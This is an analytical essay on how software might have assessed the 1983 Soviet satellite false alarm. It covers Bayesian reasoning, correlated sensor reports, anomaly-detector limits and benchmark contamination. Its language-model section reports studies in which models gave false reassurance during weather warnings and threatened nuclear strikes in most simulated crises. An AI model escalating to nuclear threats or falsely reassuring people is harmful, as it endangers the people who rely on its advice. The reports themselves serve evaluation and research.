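A program could also account for uncertainty about how reliable the system is. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck of the American command system, discusses how to treat uncertain probabilities when there is little evidence behind them. Suppose the program gives equal weight to one false alarm a year and one in a thousand years. The average is then about one every two years, and the alarm alone implies only a 2% chance of a real attack. Even if the program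 gave 99% of the weight to the lower rate, the chance would be 46%, about half the figure in the table. A small possibility that the system is poor has a large effect because a poor system produces so many more false alarms.

### The same problem in computer security

Axelsson worked out these effects for intrusion detection software, which searches a computer network's records for signs of an attack. He imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two daily intrusions that each affected ten records, so only one record in 50,000 would be evidence of an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

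Missing more intrusions made much less difference. When Axelsson lowered the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66% to 58%. Likewise, lowering Oko's detection rate from 95% to 70% would reduce the odds of a real attack after an alarm from 0.0095 to 0.007, while a tenfold change in the false-alarm rate would change them tenfold.

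Axelsson also considered how operators respond to false alarms. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but he concluded from studies of power stations, mills and ships that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. Podvig writes that operators in the Soviet early-warning forces also widely regarded their equipment as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly. This scepticism protected them against false alarms, but it could also have led them to dismiss a real attack.

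The comparison is limited because network security staff see real intrusions and can learn what they look like, while no early-warning crew has ever seen a real nuclear attack. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Axelsson's argument and recommends studying false positives as closely as true positives. That advice suits early warning particularly well, since every attack alarm available to study has been false.

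### Where the numbers could come from

The biggest unknown is the rate of real attacks. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the Nonproliferation Review, argues that classical statistics are badly suited to this kind of question because there is so little data, and uses Bayesian methods instead. These can estimate the odds of something that has never happened, but the estimate then depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

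The model by Barrett and colleagues shows how heavily. They estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles in response to a false alarm. The model uses a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster, and treats false alarms as random events that occur at a constant average rate. When something has had n chances to happen and never has, their supplement gives its probability p the distribution

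f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ,

which has an average of 1/(n + 2). The model needs this formula for the chance that leaders would launch after a false alarm had reached the highest level. For calm periods, the supplement counts one relevant case, the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, so the average chance of a launch is 1/3. For crises, it counts none, and the average is 1/2.

Anyone who accepts Podvig's description of Soviet procedure would find 1/3 far too high. The model's final estimates are correspondingly uncertain, with a median risk of a mistaken launch of about 0.9% a year and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Barrett and colleagues give less weight to particular values than to ranges and overall trends.

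One of those trends resembles the lesson about reliable systems, but the reason is different. Lowering the rate of false alarms in the model reduced the risk of war by less than the same proportion. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that people dismiss them, so the model gives each new alarm a higher chance of reaching the top level. In the worked example, the alarm itself becomes more believable. The two effects could occur together, but the model does not confirm the worked example.

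In other published models, too, the launch policy matters a great deal. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used false-alarm data from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. They concluded that, if the superpowers launched on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, an American thesis, found accidental war not very probable under a policy of launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, launch on warning requires an attack signal from either satellites or radars, while launch under attack requires signals from both. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, argue that the choice of policy should depend partly on how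 reliable the warning is.

The 2% and the 80% in the worked example are judgements about American war plans and Soviet software. None of these models could have produced them, and a programmer in 1982 would have had to guess them too.

### Five detections from one satellite

Oko reported five launches, but they count as five separate pieces of evidence only if the detections were independent. Suppose a single detection is 100 times more likely if a missile is there than if it is not. Five independent detections would have a combined likelihood ratio of 100⁵, or ten billion. If a single cause produced all five, the combined ratio would stay at about 100, because once that cause was present, the later detections would follow whether or not there was an attack.

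Whether the later detections were independent is enough to reverse the conclusion. In the worked example, the odds of a real attack after the first alarm were 0.0095 to 1. Four more independent detections, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would raise the odds to 950,000 to 1, while four repeats of the same error would leave them at 0.0095 to 1.

Under both explanations of the 1983 alarm, the missile reports had a common cause. If sunlit clouds triggered them, the same satellite was observing clouds lit by the same sunlight. If the software was at fault, it probably mishandled each signal in the same way. Oko's warning became more serious as the number of reported missiles rose, but the later reports may have added little evidence of a real attack.

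Even if the detections shared a cause, the later ones might carry some information. An isolated electrical fault, for example, might produce only one report, so five reports would make that explanation less likely. They would do little to rule out a bank of bright clouds. To weigh the repeats properly, the program would need a list of possible causes and an estimate of how often each produced several reports. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study of warning decisions before Pearl Harbor, also distinguishes between independent and correlated signals.

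A program could also make the opposite mistake of counting the same information twice. The ratio of 1/40 for "only five missiles" already compares how often real attacks and false alarms produce that total. Applying a separate ratio for each detection would use the count once as evidence for an attack and again as evidence against it.

*NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), a survey of writing on nuclear command systems, summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter. He thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing. In that case, the redundancy could mislead the people who relied on it.

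### What fusion needed in 1983

Sensor fusion needs independent confirmation, and a neighbouring Oko satellite would have provided only part of it. Its different angle guarded against a narrow reflection, but if the same program processed the data from both satellites, a software fault could have affected both. Forden and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union reserved two positions for its later backup satellites, with matching views from opposite sides of the United States. The Sun is close to one satellite's line of sight at sunrise and the other's at sunset, so at least one would always have had a clear view.

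Radar was the best available check, because it detects the echo of its own radio signal and sunlight on clouds cannot imitate a warhead. It was also late. A radar on the ground can detect a missile at height h only if the missile is within an angle θ of the radar, measured at the Earth's centre, where

cos θ = R / (R + h)

and R is again the Earth's radius. At a height of 250 kilometres, soon after its motors stop, a missile is visible from about 1,800 kilometres away. At 1,200 kilometres, roughly the top of an intercontinental missile's path, it is visible from about 3,600. The radar at Olenegorsk, in the far northwest of Russia, is about 6,800 kilometres from Malmstrom. A missile would therefore have had to cover some 3,200 kilometres before that radar could detect it, even at its greatest height.

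Until then, the likelihood ratio for silence was 1, so treating it as reassuring would have been an error. Once missiles should have been in view, silence became strong evidence against an attack. If the radar would detect a real attack 95% of the time and almost never report a false one, the ratio for continued silence is about 1/20. In the table's most dangerous case, a crisis with a very reliable system, this would reduce the chance of a real attack from 84% to 21%, and in the 5% case, to about 0.3%.

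For each reported launch, a program could have calculated when the missile should rise above each radar's horizon, and counted a radar's failure to detect it as evidence against a real attack only after that time. This would have required only the launch site, some likely targets and a standard flight path, all of which Soviet engineers had.

Waiting for a second kind of sensor leaves leaders less time to decide. For an attack by land-based missiles, the supplement by Barrett and colleagues gives a best guess of 16 minutes for Russian leaders to decide on the evidence of one kind of sensor, and 11 minutes if they wait for both. Waiting those five minutes removes most errors that are specific to satellites. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar trade-off in computer security. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal,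 which is costly, and to ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

Time also matters because crews tend to find ordinary faults. Barrett and colleagues assume that crews resolve a false alarm in about 3.5 minutes on average, and that the chance it is still unresolved falls exponentially. By that formula, 24% of false alarms would still be unresolved after 5 minutes and 6% after 10. A real attack would never turn out to be a fault, so if an alarm survived 10 minutes of checking, the odds that it was real would be about 17 times higher than when it began. This reasoning works for a broken circuit or a test tape. It fails in a case much like the one Petrov's crew faced, where the cause is a reflection that no checklist mentions and the alarm can survive every check as easily as a real launch.

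The program would also have to distinguish a working radar that detects nothing from a radar that has stopped working. According to the same supplement, NORAD took sabotage so seriously that, in a crisis, it would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Russian doctrine similarly permitted a nuclear response to an attack on key parts of the early-warning system.

Combining several sources of warning can still go wrong, as American practice shows. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. Strategic intelligence included a general judgement that war had become more likely, so in a crisis, political tension and one false satellite report could together produce a high-confidence warning.

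Under Bayes' rule, tension can also raise the odds of an attack, but it does so by raising the base rate. With a base rate a hundred times higher, the worked example gives a 49% probability of attack after the alarm, which is still not high confidence. Counting tension as a vote equal to a radar's gives it far too much weight, because tension is not evidence that a particular missile is in the air.

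### The five-missile rule

In the worked example, the small number of missiles reported lowered the odds of a real attack by a factor of 40, more than any other clue. It would also have been the easiest clue to program, as a rule that marks an alarm as probably false if the system reports five missiles or fewer. Forden and colleagues summarise Petrov's reasoning as "nobody starts a war with just five missiles", and the rule is reliable only to the extent that this is true.

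On the original figures, the rule would dismiss about 0.8 false alarms a year and wrongly dismiss a real attack about once in 5,300 years. But the calculation depends on the 2% figure, a guess about what American planners would do. If they had prepared a limited strike, meant to destroy a few targets and force the Soviet leaders to negotiate, five missiles would be much less surprising. Raising the figure from 2% to 20% raises the ratio from 1/40 to 1/4. In a crisis, the chance of a real attack after both clues would then be 5% instead of 0.5%.

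Five missiles launched by accident would still carry warheads to their targets, so it would be wrong to call the alarm false even though nobody had started a war. Podvig reports, from an interview with a Soviet weapons specialist, that the leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have considered it accidental. A program that could only choose between "attack" and "false alarm" could not represent an accidental launch. It would need to estimate separately whether the missiles existed and whether they were part of a deliberate attack.

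The rule also depends on when the program counts. A large attack may show only a few missiles at first, so a program that judged too early would dismiss it. Suppose that 60% of real attacks would still show five missiles or fewer one minute after the first detection, 20% after three minutes and 2% after ten. If the figure for false alarms stays at 80%, the likelihood ratio is 3/4 at one minute, 1/4 at three and 1/40 at ten. Petrov remembered the second report coming about a minute after the first. A small count at that stage was very weak evidence against a real attack, and it became stronger only as the minutes passed without a sixth missile.

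An attacker might also begin with only a few missiles. Forden and colleagues describe how a single submarine-launched missile with several warheads could set off nuclear explosions at high altitude and blind Russian radars before the main attack. They think this helps to explain why one research rocket caused such concern in 1995. The danger is smaller for the missile fields that Oko watched, because the long flight from Montana would leave the Soviet Union plenty of time to notice whatever followed. A submarine close to the coast would suit such an attack much better, and Barrett and colleagues estimate that Russian leaders would then have effectively no time to decide. A five-missile rule might therefore be tolerable for Oko's original task but very dangerous if engineers copied it into a system that also watched the oceans.

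Once an enemy learned of the rule, the 2% would no longer hold. If every real attack opened with five missiles, the likelihood ratio would be 100% divided by 80%, or 1.25, and a small count would slightly favour a real attack. A program that learned from experience would have a further weakness. Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to accept harmful behaviour as normal. He also repeats older security advice that an intruder should try an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because the staff are then more accustomed to false alarms. Every small alarm in Oko's records was false, so a program trained on them would give less and less weight to small alarms.

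Using the count to delay a decision would be safer than using it to dismiss the alarm. The program could report five possible launches, flag the number as unusual for a deliberate attack, and keep the warning at a lower grade until the radars had time to detect any missiles. How much harm the delay could do depends on what five missiles could destroy. They could not have disabled the Soviet missile force, but they might have killed the leaders in Moscow. Podvig says the command system had backup centres for that danger.

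Senior commanders may already have applied a similar test. Forden and colleagues report that Russian experts said their country's doctrine required detecting a massive strike before launching under attack, although some Western analysts believed a smaller one would be enough. If the Russian experts were right, and the doctrine was the same in 1983, five missiles would not have met that requirement even if Petrov had reported them as real.

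## What classifiers and anomaly detectors can do with events they have never seen

A hand-written rule, such as one that discounts small attacks, covers only the situations engineers thought of. With machine learning, they can instead train a program on recordings of ordinary signals and design it to flag unfamiliar ones. But in 1983 such a program would have had few Oko recordings to learn from, and a real nuclear attack would have been at least as unfamiliar as the false alarm.

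### How a trained classifier would have rated the signal

To replace Oko's program with a modern classifier, engineers would first have had to collect recordings with known causes and label each one "launch" or "background". During training, the classifier would have adjusted a large set of internal numbers until its answers matched the labels.

To classify a new signal, the program first converts the picture into a list of measurements called features. An engineer might choose brightness and movement, but a neural network develops its own features during training. The program then combines the features into a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual formula, called softmax, is

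p(launch) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a is the score for "launch" and b is the score for "background".

This formula has no term for "neither". A signal may fit both classes badly, but if its score for "launch" is a few points higher, the formula will still give a launch probability close to 100%.

A classifier's confidence can rise as a signal becomes less familiar. Suppose a toy classifier measures only brightness. In its training data, backgrounds have a brightness of about 2 and launches about 4, and training has made the launch score minus the background score (a − b) equal to twice the brightness minus 6. A signal with a brightness of 4 then gets an 88% probability of being a launch. A signal with a brightness of 10, far beyond anything in the recordings, gets 99.9999%, although an engineer would have good reason to trust that result less. Petrov remembered the alert as suspiciously strong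 and clear, but a classifier like this one would give a stronger signal a higher probability of being a launch.

Large neural networks make the same kind of error. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals. They also tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, with pictures from outside those categories. When they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of the familiar pictures passed, on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures passed too.

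The same study found this problem in language as well as images. It tested a program that judged whether one sentence followed from another and was right 96% of the time on familiar material. At the same 95% setting, over 90% of the examples from two unfamiliar collections passed as familiar.

### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

The simplest anomaly detector flags any signal that the classifier labels with low confidence. It needs no extra recordings, but it can mistake an ambiguous ordinary input for a foreign one, because the classifier may be unsure about either. When Li and colleagues compared foreign pictures with ordinary ones that showed several objects at once, the detectors scored only about 0.6 on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen foreign input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

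On Oko's data, this detector might have flagged a faint but real launch. If Oko's reliability rating worked at all like a modern confidence score, the detector would probably have missed the false alarm, which had the highest possible rating.

Another approach measures how far a signal lies from the training examples. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and allows for those that rise and fall together:

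d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the new signal's list of features, μ is the average for a class, and Σ describes how the features vary. The engineers would have needed a fair number of recordings of each class to estimate μ and Σ. They probably had plenty of recordings of ordinary background but few of launches.

Measuring distance from familiar examples helps only if the features capture how the new event differs from them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance method scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. A program trained to separate plumes from ordinary dark background might likewise never learn what separates a plume from an exceptional reflection. In another test, keeping only the most useful features raised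 the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose those features, and features that suited one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others.

A density model estimates how probable each possible picture is, and the detector flags the improbable ones. Around 2019, however, several groups found that such models could assign higher probabilities to foreign data than to the data they had learned from. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced the effect with two models. One trained on small pictures of clothing gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits, and one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the foreign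 data are simpler. One explanation, cited in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), is that the foreign pictures have the same average as the training pictures but vary less.

Suppose a frame has 1,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In almost every frame, the squares of the pixel values add up to roughly 1,000. The density is proportional to e raised to minus half that sum, so a blank frame, with every pixel at zero, is about e⁵⁰⁰ times as dense as a typical one, even though the camera would almost never produce it. A density model might therefore rate a smooth bright patch against black space as quite normal.

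In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging data with unusually high density as well as unusually low density. Their test detected the foreign data in several of the difficult cases. It would still have needed a good model of the entire picture, which takes far more data than modeling a few chosen features.

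The remaining approach is to train several models and flag signals on which they disagree. Training should make the models agree on familiar signals, but they may still differ on others. Li and colleagues object that models trained on more data give more similar answers, even to unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew. Oko's short record might have been an advantage, but the models would then have disagreed about many ordinary signals too. Their agreement would also have been weak evidence, since they would all have learned from the same recordings.

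In the tests, combining distance with confidence did not consistently beat either method alone. Larger networks did better, but performance improved slowly with size. Even the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an error of more than 5% on difficult unfamiliar pictures, because its features for some of them were indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.

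### What Oko's records could have taught

The main weakness of a nine-month record is that it contains few rare events. If a type of reflection occurs once in ten years on average, it has about a 7% chance of appearing in nine months of recordings. If the recordings went back to early 1981, the chance was about 24%. The reflection on the night of the alarm would therefore most likely have been the first of its kind in the detector's data. The detector could then have flagged it as unfamiliar if the features it used captured how the reflection differed from earlier ones.

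In the third week of March 1983, the Sun was almost as high over Montana at the same time of day as it was on 25 September. Those March days fell within the nine months of duty, so the Sun's position on 25 September would not have been unusual, and giving it to the detector as a feature would have helped little.

The engineers would also have had to decide when to run the detector. At the usual test setting, it flags 5% of ordinary inputs. If the satellite had produced a picture every ten seconds, as the American warning satellites did, the detector would have raised 432 flags a day. Running it only on signals the classifier had already labeled as launches would have avoided so many flags. But the detector would then have needed examples of ordinary launch reports for comparison, and Oko had very few.

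There is also a theoretical limit on what a detector can learn from familiar data, however much it receives. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines whether a learning method can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as it receives more examples. The paper identifies a condition that must hold for this to be possible, and proves that in several settings no method can do it. The difficulty is that two situations may produce identical training data but differ in what unfamiliar inputs look like, so a detector that is right for one may be wrong for the other. The paper notes that some of its conditions may not hold in practice, so the proofs do not rule out every application.

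*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of these negative results become positive under a non-uniform guarantee. A uniform guarantee fixes in advance how many examples are enough for every case, while a non-uniform guarantee allows the number to depend on the case. This is progress in the theory, but it would have helped little in 1983. A designer with nine months of data needs to know whether that is enough, and he cannot work that out from a guarantee that depends on the unknown case.

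Benchmark errors can also make published test scores misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark that had placed one of the training classes in the supposedly unknown set. The detector lost points for correctly treating that class as familiar and scored 0.326, worse than guessing. Correcting the mistake raised the score to 0.911.

### Unusual does not mean false

Even a perfect anomaly detector could only have shown whether the signal resembled Oko's earlier recordings, while Petrov had to judge whether missiles were on their way. Oko had never recorded a nuclear attack, so a real one might have triggered the same flag as the false alarm.

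The strength of a flag as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a flag in a real attack divided by the probability of a flag in a false alarm. Suppose the detector would flag 90% of false alarms that have a new cause. If it would also flag 90% of real attacks, the ratio is 1 and the flag should not change anyone's estimate. If it would flag 99% of real attacks, the ratio is 1.1 and the flag very slightly favours an attack.

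The flag is useful evidence against an attack only if real launches look familiar to the detector. Podvig's later work suggests that early Oko satellites may have observed American test launches from Vandenberg. A detector trained on enough recordings of those launches might flag only 30% of real launches. The ratio would then be 1/3, so a flag would cut the odds of an attack to a third. That would help, but it is much weaker evidence than the small number of missiles, which had an illustrative ratio of 1/40.

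This works only if the detector examines each bright spot separately. A single plume from Montana might look much like one from a test launch, but hundreds at once would be unlike anything on record, so a detector that examined the whole scene would flag a massive attack more strongly than a false alarm of five missiles.

Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make a related point. A model of ordinary data gives the probability of a signal if it is ordinary. Working out whether the signal came from another source also requires its probability under that source, and ordinary data contain no information about that. Oko's engineers would have needed some account of how attacks look and how unknown faults look, and they had neither.

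A well-designed program could therefore have reported three kinds of result.

| Output | What would support it | What should happen to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| "Launch" | The signal resembles recorded plumes | It goes forward with its usual rating |
| "Sunlit cloud", or another known cause | The signal resembles recorded examples of that cause | It goes forward with the suspected cause, and the crew looks for confirmation |
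| "Outside experience, do not rely on this classification" | The signal resembles nothing on record | It goes forward without a reliability rating |

None of these outputs is a rejection of the alarm. Rejecting it means concluding that there are no missiles, which requires evidence about the missiles themselves, such as a radar failing to detect them when it should. The most an anomaly detector could properly have done on 26 September was withdraw the "highest" rating. That would have removed a false piece of evidence from Petrov's screen, but he would still have had to decide whether the attack was real.

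### Teaching a program to recognise false alarms

If engineers know what causes false alarms, they can add a class for those causes. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix for a classifier, but it works only when the examples in the new class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

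Soviet engineers could have added a "sunlit cloud" class after September 1983, when they had an example. To add it earlier, someone would have had to suspect the problem and collect or simulate the right kind of reflection. That was conceivable, because the engineers knew that reflections could blind the sensor. But if a fault in the software's own processing caused the alarm, examples of cloud might not have helped.

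The Chinese paper *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) attributes the 1983 alarm to sunlight reflecting off high cloud and proposes a classifier that would learn from a library of false-alarm sources. The library would draw on records of hot spots on the ground, surface reflectivity, weather satellites and predicted orbits, and list when and where each source appears, how bright it is and what shape it has. When a signal crossed the alarm threshold, the classifier would compare it with the library and tell the operators if it looked like a known false source. The system would then add the event to the library. This design is sound for causes that recur and keeps the operator in charge, but the paper reports no test of it.

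According to the same review, the American SBIRS satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which 403 were missiles. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives a much higher ratio of about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. The two counts probably refer to different stages of processing. Northrop Grumman says its machine-learning algorithms remove 80% of the false tracks, which would still leave about 240 for each launch.

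Northrop's software is probably the existing system closest to the program imagined here. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reports that the company trained it on real data and that it compares each object with profiles of speed, shape and altitude. If an object does not seem to be a missile, the software marks it and leaves the decision to the operator. When a country introduces a new weapon, engineers have to add it to the training data. Until they do, a real missile of that type could look like a false track. The 80% figure comes from the developer, and its value depends on how many real missiles the software would wrongly mark as false.

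Independent researchers can't easily check such claims, because there is no public collection of real images for this task. Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023) had to generate their own for *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*. They used a US Air Force simulator to produce 700,000 frames as seen from a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, and selected 161,000 of the harder frames as a benchmark. Existing neural networks, adapted to the task, consistently found more than 80% of the targets with few false alarms. An older public collection of real infrared images has only 427 images, and many of its targets are too large to stand in for a distant missile.

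Those results are encouraging for dim targets in clutter, but each simulated frame contained one target, so the networks never had to decide whether there was a target at all, as Petrov did. A simulator also includes only the effects its builders put in. If they had not thought of an extraordinary reflection, it would have been missing from both the training and test frames, and the score would have been just as high. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Research on infrared point target recognition method*, tested a method for recognising rocket plumes at different temperatures, again only on simulated satellite images.

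Clouds still cause false positives in current methods. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, lists cloud edges among the natural features that raise the false positive rate, because clouds have blurred outlines and no fixed shape. Fires can also interfere. *Radiation Interference Characteristics of Sub-pixel Fire Points on Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2021) calculates how brightly small fires shine at wavelengths around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, the two bands Oko may have used, and compares them with the exhaust of a Titan IIIB rocket. *TFCD-Net* (2024) presents a network for infrared images that models both targets and the sources of false alarms. According to the paper, earlier detectors concentrated on modelling targets and often neglected those sources.

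Civilian satellites face similar problems, and their data are open. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes a neural network that mistook highly reflective ground in dry regions for fire. Rechecking the same places on later passes removed all the false detections in the example except the brightest. Repeated checks work well against sources that fade or move but least well against strong, steady ones, and an early-warning crew does not have time to wait for another orbit.

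Adding physics seems more promising. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) uses machine learning to identify possible gas plumes in satellite images, then scores each one with a physical model of how the gas absorbs light. The combination did far better than machine learning alone. In two years of archived data, it found 157 methane releases that earlier work had missed. A missile-warning program could likewise use a learned detector to propose launches and calculations of movement and colour to test them. These tests don't require earlier examples of a particular cloud, because they depend on how rockets behave.

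Even a well-tested detector may perform worst on the cases that matter most. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets the alarm threshold of two image detectors so that they catch at least 95% of images containing fire or smoke. Both met the target overall, but while they caught more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, they caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of images with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. No reasonable threshold would catch some of the images, so stricter targets mainly produced more false alarms. A missile detector tested mostly on routine launches could similarly meet its target while doing badly on the rare launch that opened an attack.

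### Language models as a source of doubt

An early-warning centre could also ask a large language model, the general-purpose type of program behind modern chatbots, what else might explain the alarm. The crew could give it a written summary that included the number of missiles, the state of each sensor and the age of the system. Because these models are trained on a wide range of text, they might suggest causes that no one had built into a classifier. The crew could then check the suggestions against data that the model had not been given.

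The weakness of this arrangement is that the model depends on the summary. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns that language models can't independently determine what is true or whether relevant context is missing. If the summary lists the signal as passing every checkpoint with the highest reliability, the model can't check this against the signal itself.

In an experiment with weather warnings, a language model sometimes told users that conditions were calm during a warning when it had no access to the alerts. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) replayed 117 cases based on real American weather alerts. The model never made this error when it had the alerts. Without them, and with a neutral prompt, it made the error in 26 of 69 cases (38%). Instructing it to disclose that it lacked the alerts did not reduce the rate,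 which was 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model also made the opposite error, but how often depended on the prompt. In cases with no alert, it raised some alarm 87.5% of the time with a neutral prompt and never with the working system's carefully written prompt. Fadurudeen also found that test messages from the weather service had entered the data as real alerts. This is one researcher's study of a single application, and weather advice is very different from missile warning. Still, the large effect of the prompt gives a reason to doubt that a model's output reflects only the evidence when it doesn't raise an alarm.

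Researchers have mainly tested what language models would do in nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight leading models 151 expert-written scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models could hold back, or threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The researchers asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for the least consistent model to 72% for the most consistent. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

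The benchmark has no answer key and no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether the models' judgments were sound. Its evidence on consistency still matters if a model is to advise crews on alarms. If a model classifies the same alarm as doubtful once and credible the next time, a crew that queries it only once gets an answer that depends partly on chance. Repeating the query many times would show how much the answers vary, but they would not be independent evidence, because they come from the same model and the same summary.

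Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in the role of national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that they threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios. One scenario states that intelligence indicates an attempt to overthrow the regime, then describes the plot as a fact. A model that follows those instructions has little reason to question the intelligence. The high rate of threats is a reason for caution about using such models to choose a response, but it is weak evidence about whether they could recognise a false report.

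### Why a test with five missiles is contaminated

The obvious experiment is to describe the 1983 alarm to a language model and ask whether the attack is real. An answer of "false alarm" may come from the model's training data, even if it cites the small number of missiles as Petrov did. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that he thought five missiles too few for an American attack and knew that the system was new. Many other public texts give the same two reasons along with the outcome. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data, because a good score may then reflect memorization.

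Changing the names and the date would not be enough to stop a model from recognising the 1983 alarm, because a handful of missiles, a single new satellite system and a doubtful officer would still identify it. Jensen and colleagues went further with their benchmark. Their experts drew situations from the scholarly literature and rewrote them so that they no longer described a particular historical case. That reduces the problem, but a model can still recognise a familiar pattern of argument.

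A better test would change the facts so that the remembered answer is sometimes wrong. The table gives a simple design, in which a second satellite with a clear view provides strong evidence for or against a launch.

| Missiles reported | Second satellite | Best answer | Answer from the Petrov story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Detects nothing | False alarm | False alarm |
| 5 | Detects five plumes | Real launch | False alarm |
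| 500 | Detects nothing | False alarm | Real launch |
| 500 | Detects 500 plumes | Real launch | Real launch |

A model that relied only on the story would get the first case right every time but only two of the four overall, the same as guessing, while one that used the evidence would get all four. The second case is especially important because the officer who doubts the machine is right in the public retellings, and a model that learned from them may be too ready to dismiss a small real attack. The test could also use a model trained only on texts from before the 1990s, when the incident became public.

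Officers can learn from the Petrov story, so a model that advises them can reasonably know it too. But recalling a famous false alarm does not show how the model would handle one whose cause nobody has described. To test that, researchers would need to mix invented faults that have never appeared in print with invented attacks, and replace the scenarios once the answers were published.

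## How the same clues fare on other false alarms in nuclear warning

A rule that suits Petrov's alarm may fail on another. American, Soviet and Russian crews dealt with several other serious false alarms between 1960 and 1995, with causes that included the Moon, a simulated attack, a faulty chip and a research rocket. We can use these cases to check whether three clues would have helped again: too few reported missiles, a report from only one source, and a harmless cause that engineers could have known about.

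All of these alarms were false, so a program that rejected every alarm would get them all right. An evaluation of the clues therefore also has to consider whether using each one would have led a program to reject a report of a real attack.

### How often the American system raised alarms

The best public figures on how often alarms happened are American. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their information. The posts were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference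 would have added the president, but none had taken place.

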